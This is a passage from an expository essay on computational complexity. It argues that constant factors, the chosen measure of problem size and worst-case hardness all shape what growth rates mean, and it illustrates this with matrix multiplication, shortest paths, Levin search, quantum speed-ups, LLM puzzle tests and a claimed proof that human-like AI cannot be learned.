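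None of this gives a faster program. OpenAI's argument establishes the exponent without constructing an algorithm, and *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a study of OpenAI's mathematical releases, notes that it provides "no competitive finite matrix size". *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) does construct an algorithm. Like Strassen's, Pass's algorithm repeats a fixed identity, which multiplies two v × v matrices of blocks using close to v^(9/4) products. The exponent depends on a whole number c that sets how many polynomial products the construction packs together. By Pass's formula, the limiting exponent is 3 when c is 2 and about 2.69 when c is 3, and it first beats the old record when c is 10. Approaching any of these limits also takes many variables and many rounds of packing, so the identity becomes vast. Pass describes the algorithm's hidden constants as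 enormous and calls it "galactic", the usual term for an algorithm that would be faster only at sizes nobody will ever meet.

The schoolbook method needs 10^26 multiplications at about 460 million rows. At that size n^2.25 is about three million times smaller than n³, so a method with exponent 2.25 and a constant above three million would be slower than the schoolbook method at every size within the budget.

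OpenAI claimed in November 2026 that 9/4 is also the lowest possible exponent. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), gives the bound as at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, even if additions aren't counted. It adds that the computer-checked version of the proof covers only methods without division, and that nobody has announced an independent review. Some caution seems right, since OpenAI withdrew three other papers in October over a sign error, according to Xataka's *Hemos pasado 57 años buscando el 'santo grial' de las multiplicaciones*. Because the bound includes a constant, it applies at every size. At n = 1,024 it requires about three million multiplications, roughly a hundredth of what Strassen's method uses. So even if the claim holds and the exponent is settled, nobody would know the fewest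 multiplications needed at that size to within a factor of about a hundred.

### Shortest paths

In 1959 Edsger Dijkstra published a method for finding the shortest route from one junction in a network to every other. It always extends its routes from the nearest unfinished junction, so it sorts the junctions by distance along the way. In a sparse network, where each junction has only a few roads, this takes about n log n steps for n junctions. Duan, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Sorting Barrier for Directed Single-Source Shortest Paths*, found a method that avoids the full sort by recursively splitting the junctions into groups and repeatedly shrinking the set it has to search from. It takes about n log^(2/3) n steps on sparse networks, and was the first method to beat Dijkstra's bound when roads can be one-way.

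Both running times have the same power of n, so the crossover depends on their logarithmic factors. If the new method's constant is r times Dijkstra's, they take equal time when log₂ n = r³, or n* = 2^(r³). That is 256 junctions if r is 2, about 134 million if r is 3, and about 10^301 if r is 10.

Castro, Clementino and de Freitas (2025), in *Implementation and Experimental Analysis of the Duan et al. (2025) Algorithm*, wrote Dijkstra's algorithm and the new method in C++ and timed them on random networks, grids and American road maps. Dijkstra's algorithm was faster every time, usually by a factor of three to four. On random networks with 34 million junctions, it took 22 seconds, while the new method took 84. On the full US road network, with 23 million junctions, it took about 4 seconds, while the new method took about 19.

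For most kinds of network, the fitted constant of the new method was nine or ten times Dijkstra's. At 34 million junctions the better growth rate recovers a factor of only 2.9, the cube root of 25, so the new method still takes about three times as long. For the most favourable type of network, Castro and colleagues' average estimate of the crossover was 10^212 junctions, and the lowest end of any 95% confidence interval was 10^67. These estimates are very sensitive to errors in the ratio of the constants, because the formula cubes the ratio and then uses it as an exponent. But the ratio would have to be too high by a factor of three before the crossover came near the size of a real road network.

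The growth rate can still greatly change where the crossover falls. For networks of two-way roads, some of the same researchers had already found a method in 2023 in which the power of the logarithm is about 1/2 instead of 2/3, and *A Faster Undirected Single-Source Shortest Path Algorithm* (2026) reduces the slowly growing factors that remain. If the constant is nine times Dijkstra's and those factors are ignored, the crossover is at about 10^219 junctions with a power of 2/3 and about 2 × 10^24 with a power of 1/2. Both are far more junctions than any real road network has, so the improvement doesn't help anyone planning a journey.

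### A search that is optimal up to a constant

In 1973 Leonid Levin described a search whose growth rate nobody can beat. It applies to any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, such as finding values that satisfy a formula. The method runs every possible program and gives the shorter ones more time. Marcus Hutter describes a version that works in phases in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*:

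1. In phase i, take every program p that is shorter than i bits. Call its length l(p).
2. Run p for 2^(i−l(p)) steps, so that a program one bit longer gets half as much time.
3. Check whatever p produces, and stop if it solves the problem.
4. If no program has succeeded, start phase i + 1, in which every program gets twice as long.

Programmers can choose a code in which no program is the beginning of another. The time shares 2^(−l(p)) then add up to at most one, so phase i takes at most 2^i steps, and all the phases up to i take fewer than 2^(i+1). Now suppose the best program for the problem is L bits long and needs t steps, including the check. It succeeds, at the latest, in the first phase that gives it t steps, and by then the whole search has taken fewer than

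4 · 2^L · t steps.

The length L doesn't depend on the size of the instance, so 4 · 2^L is a constant factor. If the best program takes n² steps, Levin's search takes O(n²) steps, even though whoever runs it doesn't know the best program. So if any polynomial algorithm for satisfiability exists, Levin's search, which we already know how to write, finds a satisfying assignment in polynomial time whenever there is one.

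Levin search would be no help in practice. With a budget of 10^26 steps, it can reach programs of at most 84 bits, about ten characters of text, and only if the program finishes in a single step. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) describes a variant, found by Hutter, that reduces the multiplier to five. It searches for a proof that some program is correct and fast, then runs that program. But the time spent searching is exponential in the proof's length, so the huge constant remains, though it is now added to the running time instead of multiplying it.

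Suppose someone uses Levin's search to look for an intelligent program, and has an automatic test that only such a program can pass. If the shortest one is a million bits long, about the size of a small photograph, the search would find it within 4 · 2^1,000,000 · t steps, where t is the time the program takes to pass the test. If t is polynomial in the test size n, then so is the search time, and someone could truthfully report that finding an intelligent program takes polynomial time. But the difficulty of finding the program is in the factor 2^1,000,000, which is about 10^301,030, and a statement about growth in n omits this factor because it doesn't depend on n.

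A polynomial growth rate is therefore no evidence that an intelligent program is easy to find. Such programs may still be easier to find than Levin's bound suggests, because the bound is an upper limit for a search that doesn't use information from near misses. Methods that build on partial successes may need far fewer steps.

### The quadratic quantum speed-up

Researchers have estimated the constant for search itself in quantum computing. Finding one marked item among N by trying them in turn takes up to N trials. Lov Grover showed in 1996 that a quantum computer needs only about √N steps, and related algorithms give the same quadratic speed-up for many optimisation problems.

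In *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage*, Babbush, McClean and colleagues (2020) asked when a quantum computer's better growth rate would make it faster. They compared a quantum computer that makes M calls to a subroutine with an ordinary computer that makes M^d calls, where d is 2 for a quadratic speed-up. If a call takes time t_Q on the quantum computer and t_C on the ordinary one, the crossover is at M = (t_Q/t_C)^(1/(d−1)). For d = 2, the quantum computer is faster only on problems that take it longer than t_Q²/t_C.

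Quantum hardware makes frequent errors, and correcting them is slow. Babbush and colleagues estimated that one logic operation, the Toffoli gate, would take about 170 microseconds on an error-corrected machine, while an ordinary processor completes a cycle in about a third of a nanosecond. If a call needs just 100 such operations, the quantum machine catches up after 2.4 hours. But ordinary computers can divide a search among many processors, and with 3,000 of them the break-even time rises to about a year.

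They also analysed simulated annealing, an optimisation method that makes random changes to a solution and accepts changes for the worse less often as it runs. A call took an estimated 440 milliseconds on the quantum machine and 7 nanoseconds on the ordinary one.

| Speed-up | Break-even against one processor | Against a thousandfold parallel speed-up | Against a millionfold parallel speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
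| Quadratic | 320 days | 880 years | 880,000 years |
| Cubic | 58 minutes | 1.3 days | 40 days |
| Quartic | 2.9 minutes | 29 minutes | 4.9 hours |

These are all estimates, because no large error-corrected quantum computer exists, and most of the assumptions favour the quantum side. The estimates depend heavily on the exponent. If the classical side gets a millionfold speed-up from running in parallel, moving from a quadratic to a quartic quantum advantage cuts the break-even run time from 880,000 years to a few hours.

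Later estimates mostly agree about quadratic speed-ups. *Quantum Deep Learning Still Needs a Quantum Leap* (2025) puts the total overhead, including parallelism and error correction, at about 10^13. Grover's algorithm would then be faster only if √N exceeded 10^13, meaning a search through more than 10^26 possibilities. *A Realistic End-to-End Runtime Crossover Estimation for Quantum-Enhanced Training* (November 2026) cited the finding that quadratic speed-ups are unlikely to survive error correction when the ordinary method can run in parallel.

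Results for other algorithms are more hopeful. *Threshold for Fault-tolerant Quantum Advantage with the Quantum Approximate Optimization Algorithm* (2025) considers speed-ups from quadratic to quartic, and estimates that a quantum computer could overtake the best ordinary solvers on a type of satisfiability problem with 179 variables in a few hours. It would need about 74 million physical qubits, the basic units of quantum hardware. *Practical advantage beyond the quadratic speedup limit with fully-quantum walks* (2026) calculates that the best earlier method of its kind would break even after about 1,000 years, and that a better algorithm would do so in under a day on the same optimistic hardware.

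### How far constants can fall

Constant factors can change. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by Gwern Branwen, points out that careful code and specialised chips can speed up a program by several orders of magnitude, and that a determined user can also buy thousands or millions of times more computing power. But how much this helps depends on where the constant comes from.

Hardware that speeds up both methods equally does not change the crossover size, because the ratio a/b stays the same. It only brings larger instances within the budget. On a computer a million times faster, Dijkstra's method would still finish before its rival on every road network on Earth.

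Engineering that improves only one method does change the ratio of the constants, and when the exponents are close, a small change in that ratio greatly changes the crossover size. With exponents of 2.9 and 3, halving the ratio divides the crossover size by 1,024. If programmers could cut the constant of the 2025 shortest-path method from nine times Dijkstra's to three times, the crossover would drop from about 10^219 junctions to 134 million. That might well happen, since Dijkstra's own method improved too. It took n² steps when first implemented, and *An Empirical Evaluation of BMSSP and Dijkstra's Algorithm for the Lightning Network* (2025) dates the practical improvement to 1977, when Donald Johnson introduced a better way of storing the unfinished junctions.

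Faster gates could also help quantum computers a lot, because the break-even time for a quadratic speed-up falls with the square of the gate speed. In the annealing example with a thousandfold parallel speed-up, gates ten times faster would reduce the break-even time from 880 years to 8.8 years, gates a hundred times faster to 32 days, and gates a thousand times faster to 7.7 hours. Babbush and colleagues thought a thousandfold increase in gate speed would probably take a significant breakthrough, partly because the time needed to measure a qubit limits how fast gates can run. Ordinary processors are improving too, which raises the break-even time.

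Faster hardware cannot overcome Levin's constant. Each doubling of speed lets the search handle programs one bit longer, so a millionfold improvement adds only 20 bits. Physics also limits the number of doublings. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10^−21 joules. If each step of the search erased one bit using this minimum energy, the Sun's entire output for a year would power about 4 × 10^54 steps, enough for programs of about 180 bits. Colder machines would use less energy, and reversible ones could in principle avoid the limit, but each doubling would still add only one bit. Finding a million-bit program this way would require first working out all but a couple of hundred of its bits by other means.

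## What counts as the size of the problem

Levin's search takes at most 4 · 2^L · t steps, where t is the running time of the best program and L is its length. This bound is linear in t and exponential in L, so whether the search counts as polynomial depends on which of the two we call the problem size. Many procedures allow a similar choice, which can change the growth from polynomial to exponential even though the procedure stays the same.

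### One procedure, two growth rates

Trial division finds a factor of a whole number N by dividing it by 2, 3, 4 and so on until a division leaves no remainder. If N has any factor besides 1 and itself, it has one no larger than √N, so about √N divisions are enough. The effort is polynomial in N with an exponent of 1/2, which is better than linear. But a number with d digits is around 10^d, so the method takes about 10^(d/2) divisions, and every two extra digits multiply the effort by ten. A 20-digit number needs up to 10^10 divisions, which a laptop can do in minutes. Even 10^26 divisions are only enough for numbers of up to about 52 digits. RSA encryption, which would fail if anyone could factor its numbers, typically uses numbers of more than 600 digits.

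Complexity theorists measure the size of N by its length in bits, so they call trial division exponential. Switching from bits to decimal digits divides the length by about 3.3, which affects only the constants. But if someone wrote N as N tally marks, trial division would take fewer steps than reading the input.

Ladha and colleagues give an example in which the procedure looks even simpler. Each number in the Fibonacci sequence is the sum of the two before it, so anyone can reach the nth one with pen and paper by adding n times. But the nth Fibonacci number has about 0.69n bits. If n is 10^30, which takes 31 digits to write, the answer has about 7 × 10^29 bits, and just writing it down would exceed the budget.

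The courier from the first section, who is looking for parcels that together weigh 100 kilograms, can avoid trying all 10^27 subsets of 90 parcels if every parcel weighs a whole number of kilograms. The courier keeps a list of the totals from 0 to 100 and ticks the ones that some set of parcels can reach. At first only 0 is ticked. For each parcel, the courier adds its weight to every total already ticked, then ticks the results. This takes about 90 × 100, or 9,000, steps. The same idea solves the knapsack problem, in which the parcels also have values and the courier wants the most valuable load that a van can carry.

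The effort is the number of parcels times the capacity. If the courier weighs in grams, the list has 100,000 totals instead of 100, and each further digit of precision makes the list ten times longer. Theorists call such a method pseudo-polynomial, meaning that its effort is polynomial in the values of the numbers in the input but not in their length in bits.

The distinction hardly matters for a real courier, because the list would take more steps than trying every subset only if weights were measured in units lighter than a molecule of insulin. The distinction matters when the digits of the weights encode something else. The standard conversion of a satisfiability problem into a parcel problem gives each weight one digit for each variable and each clause, so a formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses produces 500-digit weights and a list of about 10^500 totals. A method that took polynomial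 time in the length of the weights would put satisfiability in P.

Engineers who check programs automatically face the same problem. To prove that a program never reaches a forbidden state, such as two trains on one stretch of track, a checker can explore every state the program could be in, with effort proportional to the number of states. A state is a combination of values for all the program's variables. Two 32-bit variables allow about 1.8 × 10^19 combinations, and a third raises this to 8 × 10^28. The effort therefore grows linearly with the number of states but exponentially with the number of variables, which are chosen by the engineer who writes the program.

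### Splitting the size in two

When one part of the input causes the exponential growth, it helps to measure that part separately. Parameterized complexity, which Rod Downey and Michael Fellows developed in the 1990s, measures an instance by its overall size n and a second number k, the parameter. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if some method solves it in f(k) · n^c steps, where f can be any function, however fast it grows, and the exponent c doesn't depend on k.

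Suppose a museum wants to place k guards at the junctions of its corridors so that every corridor has a guard at one end or the other. One method starts with any corridor that has no guard. One of its two ends must get one, so the method tries each end in turn and repeats with the corridors that remain. After k choices there are no guards left, so the method explores at most 2^k sequences of choices, and each choice takes at most one pass through the list of corridors. For 20 guards, a million junctions and three million corridors, the method takes fewer than 10^13 steps. Trying every choice of 20 junctions would mean checking about 4 × 10^101 sets.

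The fire-station problem from earlier looks similar, but its exponent grows with the number of stations if the strong exponential time hypothesis is true. An unguarded corridor leaves only two options, whereas a site without a nearby fire station can have thousands of neighbours, any of which might be the right place to build. Both problems involve exponential growth, but in the museum problem the growth is exponential in the number of guards, which may well be small, and the size of the building adds only a linear factor.

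This describes the growth more accurately than a single rate does, but actual numbers are still needed. For a fixed k, f(k) is a constant factor, but it can be very large. The museum search reaches its budget of 10^26 steps at about 63 guards. Levin's search has the same form, with the program length L as its parameter.

### What one step costs

The measured effort also depends on a choice of unit. According to Ladha and colleagues, Cobham and Edmonds both recognised how hard it is to say exactly what one step of an algorithm is.

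The number of steps a task takes can depend heavily on whether the length of the numbers is counted. In *Factoring Numbers in O(log n) Arithmetic Steps*, Shamir (1977) counted each addition, subtraction, multiplication or whole-number division as one step, however long the numbers were. By that count, he could find a factor of any composite number n in a number of steps proportional to the length of n in bits.

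His method uses factorials, where i! is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to i. If n is composite and greater than 4, it divides (n − 1)!. Let i be the smallest number for which n divides i!. Since n divides i! but not (i − 1)!, i must share a factor greater than 1 with n. The largest factor they share is a proper factor of n, since i is less than n. For n = 18, i is 6, because 18 divides 6! = 720 but not 5! = 120. The largest factor that 6 and 18 share is 6, which is a proper factor of 18.

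Once n divides one factorial, it divides all the later ones, so a search that keeps halving the range finds i after about log n trials. The search also needs a fast way to compute enormous factorials. Shamir built them from binomial coefficients, which count the ways to choose some things from a larger set, and computed many coefficients in one calculation. For example, squaring 1,001 twice gives 1,004,006,004,001, whose blocks of digits are 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1. These are the numbers of ways to choose none, one, two, three or four things from a set of four. By packing small numbers into one long number like this, a program can do any amount of arithmetic in what counts as a single step.

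The longest numbers in Shamir's method have about n² bits. For a 20-digit n, that is around 10^40 bits, while trial division needs at most 10^10 ordinary divisions. Shamir said that his result doesn't mean anyone can factor numbers in polynomial time on a Turing machine.

Shamir also co-invented RSA, which relies on factoring being hard. In *Polynomial Time and Extravagant Models*, Levin (2003) wrote that "this result brought a dismissal of the unit-cost model, not RSA". Levin thought people should be just as suspicious of Peter Shor's polynomial-time method of factoring on a quantum computer. Such a machine's state consists of exponentially many numbers called amplitudes, most of them tiny. Levin objected that the laws of physics would have to hold for these numbers to hundreds of decimal places, when nobody had seen a law hold to much more than a dozen.

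The usual reply is that error correction tolerates a small fixed error in every operation, so operations don't need to be accurate to hundreds of decimal places. Levin knew about error correction but doubted that it could handle the kinds of disturbances that really occur. In this case, how much effort one step should count as depends partly on physics.

None of this affects the yardstick of 5 × 10^26 operations. The chips that train AI models work on numbers of a fixed, short length, so it is fair to count each operation as one unit.

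### The rescaling rule

The examples that changed the measure of size all follow one rule. Suppose the effort is c · n^k and someone replaces n with another measure, m.

- If m = n^j, then n = m^(1/j), so the effort is c · m^(k/j). The exponent changes from k to k/j.
- If m = log₂ n, then n = 2^m, so the effort is c · 2^(km). Polynomial growth has become exponential.

Trial division is the second case with k = 1/2. For a procedure that takes n² steps, the rule gives the following.

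| Measure of size (m) | Effort in terms of m |
|---|---|
| √n | m^4 |
| n | m^2 |
| n² | m |
| log₂ n | 4^m |
| 2^n | (log₂ m)² |

Multiplying the measure of size by a fixed number changes only the constant factor. But if the measure can be replaced by any increasing function of it, the effort can have any exponent. For example, defining the size as the seventh root of the effort gives an exponent of 7. An exponent is therefore uninformative until someone has fixed the measure of size and justified it independently of the effort.

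How we measure a problem's size doesn't affect whether the work fits within the budget. A particular 60-digit number takes the same number of divisions whether we call its size 60 or 10^60. The measure does change what "twice as large" means, so it can mislead us when we extrapolate from small cases to large ones or compare two tasks that people have measured differently.

### Chess ratings

Arpad Elo's rating system gives differences in chess achievement a precise meaning. A player rated D points above an opponent should score 10^(D/400) points for every point the opponent scores, where a draw is worth half a point to each player. A player with a 400-point lead should therefore outscore the opponent ten to one.

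Suppose a chess program gains 60 rating points every time its computing time doubles. If the size of the problem is measured in rating points gained, computing time grows exponentially. A gain of 600 points takes ten doublings, or 1,024 times the computation, and a gain of 1,200 points takes about a million times.

We can also measure the same program by its odds against a fixed opponent. A gain of 600 points multiplies the odds by about 32 and takes 10 doublings of computation, a factor of 1,024. A gain of 1,200 points multiplies the odds by 1,000 and takes 20 doublings, a factor of about a million. Computation therefore grows as about the square of the odds. In general, if a program gains g points per doubling, the exponent is about 120/g. For a program that gained 120 points per doubling, computation would grow linearly with the odds but still exponentially with the rating.

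A third description uses the expected score as a share of the points available. Raising this share from 90% to 99% multiplies the odds by 11 and the required computation by about 120. Going from 99% to 99.9% multiplies the computation by about another 100, and no amount of computation reaches 100%.

So someone could use the same data to report that the search effort needed for better chess grows exponentially, that it grows only as the square of the improvement, or that progress is approaching a limit. Ratings are convenient because differences add up. If Anna is 200 points ahead of Ben and Ben is 200 ahead of Carla, then Anna is 400 ahead of Carla. But that convenience doesn't make one rating point a natural unit of skill. The same goes for the loss that developers use to measure a language model's achievement.

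### Disks or moves

A choice of this kind arose in June 2025 in an argument about whether AI models can reason. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) tested models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. It used four puzzles that can be made harder by adding pieces. The best known is Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one.

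The models did well with a few disks, but their accuracy fell to almost zero at around eight or nine disks. They also wrote less reasoning as they approached that point, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the algorithm made little difference. Shojaee and colleagues described this as a collapse and suggested that the models had fundamental limits.

The main graphs had the number of disks on the horizontal axis. Solving a puzzle with n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, and a single wrong move counted as failure. A player who knows the method perfectly but slips on 1% of moves would therefore fail more often as disks were added.

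| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 93% |
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% |

If we plot this player's performance against the number of disks, it also seems to collapse at around eight, although nothing about their play has changed. A sudden fall in such a plot is therefore weak evidence of a sudden failure to reason.

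Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment largely drafted with the AI model Claude Opus, objected that solution length is a poor measure of difficulty. Tower of Hanoi takes many moves, but each is easy to work out. Asked for a program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models answered correctly in under 5,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that language models read and write). The full list of 32,767 moves would have taken more than 300,000. Lawsen ran only a few trials and called them preliminary. Lawsen also pointed out that some instances of another puzzle, River Crossing, had no solution, so the models were bound to fail them.

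Shojaee and colleagues revised their paper, dropped the unsolvable cases and replied to their critics. One good reply was that a lack of space couldn't explain the failures, because in Tower of Hanoi with ten disks the first wrong move typically came after about 100 of the 1,023 moves. They also plotted accuracy against the number of moves, and the results differed between puzzles. Models solved more than half of the Tower of Hanoi instances that took about 100 moves, yet failed at River Crossing with three pairs of people, which takes 11. So the number of moves isn't a common measure of difficulty either. The first mistake also sometimes came earlier with 12 disks than with 10, which a constant error rate per move wouldn't explain.

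Much stronger models have replaced the ones in these tests, so the scores are out of date. Later work is more informative about measurement. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, solve the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They gave it the strategy and asked for each move in a new request that showed only the current position and the previous move. For each move, they collected answers until one was three votes ahead of any other.

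If a model gets one answer in 1,000 wrong, it has essentially no chance of making a million correct moves in a row. The voting rule lowers the chance of a wrong move to about one in a billion, and by Meyerson and colleagues' formula the whole solution then succeeds about 99.9% of the time. The error rate per move stayed nearly constant as they added disks. They estimate that the cost grows as s log s, where s is the number of moves. This is encouraging, as they say, but by the rescaling rule the same cost grows exponentially with the number of disks n, at roughly n · 2^n.

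Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, kept the number of disks at ten and varied the number of moves they asked for, which separates the two measures of size. They supplied a simple rule for finding each move, and accuracy still fell as the list of moves grew. A formula in which small errors build up over the length of the task fitted these results well, and it also fitted most of their other tasks, such as reversing lists and multiplying. A constant rate of independent slips, like that of the imaginary player above, didn't fit well. They conclude that the models failed because noise accumulated, not because they stopped reasoning. For long lists, the formula predicts that accuracy falls as a power of the number of moves. That would be an exponential fall in the number of disks, so even the description of how models fail depends on which measure is used.

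The number of moves is a worse measure of problem size for a puzzle in which some moves are much harder than others. In Checkers Jumping, the player swaps two rows of n pieces along a line, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found that the model o4-mini rarely got any one move wrong in Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, which takes 4,095 moves. In Checkers Jumping with 12 pieces a side, which takes only 168 moves, it got most moves right but failed at a few of them more than half the time. Voting can't fix a move that the model usually gets wrong. Letting the model look several moves ahead helped, and it then solved the 13-piece version in 76% of attempts.

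Different models also got stuck on different moves, so there may be no single number, whether disks, pieces or moves, that measures how hard a puzzle is for every model. *The Illusion of Thinking* comes close to this view, since Shojaee and colleagues say they use their measure mostly to track a model's performance within one puzzle. Tests still use disks to measure size, but with more caveats. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), which covers nine puzzles and newer models, notes that each extra disk doubles the length of the solution, so small errors compound quickly.

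### Natural measures and arbitrary ones

Length in bits is a natural measure for most problems in computer science, because someone has to write the input down and a program usually has to read it. Sensible ways of writing it mostly differ in length by at most a fixed power, so by the rescaling rule, switching between them doesn't change which problems are polynomial. The output of one program can also be the input of the next, so we can add up the effort of a chain of programs in the same unit.

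Even when growth is known to be polynomial, the exponent depends on how size is measured. The schoolbook method multiplies two n-by-n matrices in n³ steps, but each matrix has n² entries, so the exponent is 1.5 when size is the number of entries. Edmonds's method for matching n points takes n^4 steps. When most points are joined, the list of lines is about n² long, so the number of steps is roughly the square of the input length. This rarely causes confusion, because people working on these problems know which n the others mean.

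Intelligence has no such convention. The most familiar scale, IQ, comes from ranking people. Test designers set the average at 100 and stretch the scores to fit a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15, so a person with an IQ of 140 isn't twice as intelligent as one with 70. If scores follow the bell curve exactly, finding someone above 130 by testing people at random takes about 44 tests on average, finding someone above 145 takes 740, and finding someone above 160 takes 32,000. The effort grows faster than exponentially in IQ points but exactly linearly if we measure intelligence by how rare it is, and neither measure is obviously wrong.

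The choice is even wider for minds in general. The size could be the number of neurons, the length of a genome or a score on some test, and nobody has shown that these are fixed powers of one another. Until people agree on a measure, a claim that effort grows polynomially or exponentially with intelligence has very little meaning. It makes more sense to name a particular ability, such as passing an exam or running a company, and ask how much effort it would take to build something that has it.

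## Worst cases, and the claimed proof that human-like AI cannot be learned

Even with an agreed measure of size, two instances of the same size can differ enormously in difficulty. Complexity theorists usually rate a problem by its worst case, so even if they prove that every method is slow in that case, some method may still be fast on every instance that comes up in practice.

### Hard problems that people solve anyway

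Satisfiability is the standard example. A modern solver picks a value for one variable, works out what follows, and repeats this until it finds a solution or a contradiction. After a contradiction, it finds the choices that caused it and adds a clause forbidding that combination. Engineers who check chips and software routinely use such solvers on formulas with more than a million variables.

In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a solver to answer the old question of whether the whole numbers from 1 to N can be split into two groups so that neither contains a, b and c with a² + b² = c². This is possible up to N = 7,824 and impossible from 7,825 onwards. After simplification, the formula for 7,825 had 3,745 variables and so about 10^1127 possible assignments. The solver ruled them all out in two days on 800 processor cores, or about 4 × 10^17 processor cycles.

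Much smaller formulas can be too hard for the same kind of solver. A formula with 380 variables can encode the claim that twenty pigeons sit in nineteen holes and no two share a hole. The claim is obviously false, but Armin Haken proved in 1985 that, with the style of reasoning most solvers use, the number of steps needed to disprove it grows exponentially with the number of pigeons.

The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest round trip through a list of cities. The best-known exact method with a guaranteed running time takes about n² · 2^n steps for n cities, so 10^26 steps are enough for about 73 cities. In 2006 a team including David Applegate, Robert Bixby, Vašek Chvátal and William Cook solved an instance whose 85,900 cities were points on a computer chip. It has about 10^386,500 possible tours. The team's program used linear programming to calculate a lower bound on the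 tour length, and raised the bound until it matched the length of a tour they already had. This took 136 years of processor time across many machines, or about 10^19 cycles. Stefan Hougardy and Xianghui Zhong later designed instances with about 200 cities that took the same program up to a million times longer than ordinary instances of that size.

Both problems are NP-hard. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would give polynomial-time methods for every problem in NP. Most theorists believe that no such method exists. But NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and algorithms with a terrible worst case, like the simplex method, often work well in practice.

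### Problems that are hard nearly every time

Ciphers would be useless if only a few of their keys were hard to find. The AES cipher, which protects much of the world's internet traffic, often uses 128-bit keys. A spy who has a message and its encrypted version could try the keys one by one, but there are about 3.4 × 10^38 of them, and 10^26 trials would cover only about one key in three trillion. The best published shortcut cuts the work to about a quarter. As far as anyone knows, a key chosen at random is as hard to find as any other.

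Ciphers also provide learning problems that are hard in typical cases. Suppose a learner sees many inputs, each with the first bit of its encryption under a fixed secret key, and has to predict that bit for new inputs. If the cipher is secure, no feasible method will do noticeably better than a coin toss. The same is true when the hidden rule is a suitably random circuit. According to *the subset parity learning problem*, a post on the Alignment Forum, standard complexity assumptions imply that no polynomial-time method gets reliable information about such a circuit.

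Typical-case hardness is a stronger claim than worst-case hardness, and nobody has shown that it follows from worst-case hardness for NP as a whole. Even typical-case hardness may not be enough for a cipher, whose designer has to produce hard puzzles along with their solutions. Ciphers depend on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. In *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland*, Hirahara and Nanashima describe it as a long-standing open question whether such functions must exist if NP problems are hard on average.

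Showing that a particular task is infeasible therefore requires evidence that its own instances are among the hard ones. For ciphers, that evidence is decades of failed attacks on randomly chosen keys.

### The Ingenia theorem

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim to prove that nobody can feasibly build human-like AI by having it learn from human data. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can draw error-free, unbiased examples of human behaviour and use any learning method, including ones not yet invented.

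Each example pairs a situation with a behaviour, both written as strings of zeros and ones. The problem size n is the number of bits needed to describe a situation. Ingenia's task, which van Rooij and colleagues call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program of at most K bits that acts in a human-like way more often than a random choice would. In symbols, the program A must satisfy

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n),

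where s is a randomly drawn situation, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours that people might show in situation s. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the success rate of pure chance. The margin ε(n) can be small, but for large n it must be at least 1/n^d for some fixed d. Ingenia's method also doesn't have to work every time. It needs to succeed with a probability that is again at least one over some polynomial in n.

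This standard is very low. If n is 100, d is 1 and half of all behaviours would pass as human, the program has to be right only 51% of the time, and the method might only need to find such a program in one run out of a hundred. Van Rooij and colleagues also accept, for the sake of argument, that human thinking is a form of computation, which guarantees that a good enough program exists.

Their proof starts from another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. A computer can draw examples from some source, each consisting of an n-bit string and a one-bit label. It is told that one of two things is true:

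1. Some efficient program of at most k bits predicts every label correctly.
2. No program of at most k bits is right more often than 1/2 + 1/2^(n^a), where a is a fixed number between 0 and 1.

The computer has to decide which of the two cases holds. Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, proved that learning programs in this sense is NP-hard, even though the two cases look easy to tell apart.

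Suppose Ingenia had a polynomial-time method for AI-by-Learning. A computer could then solve Perfect-vs-Chance by treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, running Ingenia's method many times, and testing each resulting program on fresh examples. With the numbers above, a thousand runs would almost certainly include a success in case 1, and 200,000 test examples per program would be enough to tell 51% from 50%. In case 2 there is no such program, so nothing would pass the test. A polynomial-time method for AI-by-Learning would therefore give one for Perfect-vs-Chance. The margin has to be at least one over a polynomial because the number of test examples grows as 1/ε², so a much smaller margin would need more than polynomially many.

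Van Rooij and colleagues call AI-by-Learning "provably infeasible", but their formal claim is that it is NP-hard. Their result, like Hirahara's, uses reductions that make random choices, so if Ingenia's method existed, every problem in NP would have a randomised polynomial-time algorithm with a small chance of error. To conclude that the method doesn't exist, they must assume that some problems in NP have no such algorithm. This assumption is unproved, but it isn't the weak point of the argument, since nearly all theorists believe it and it is weaker than the strong exponential time hypothesis.

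### Any distribution, or the human one

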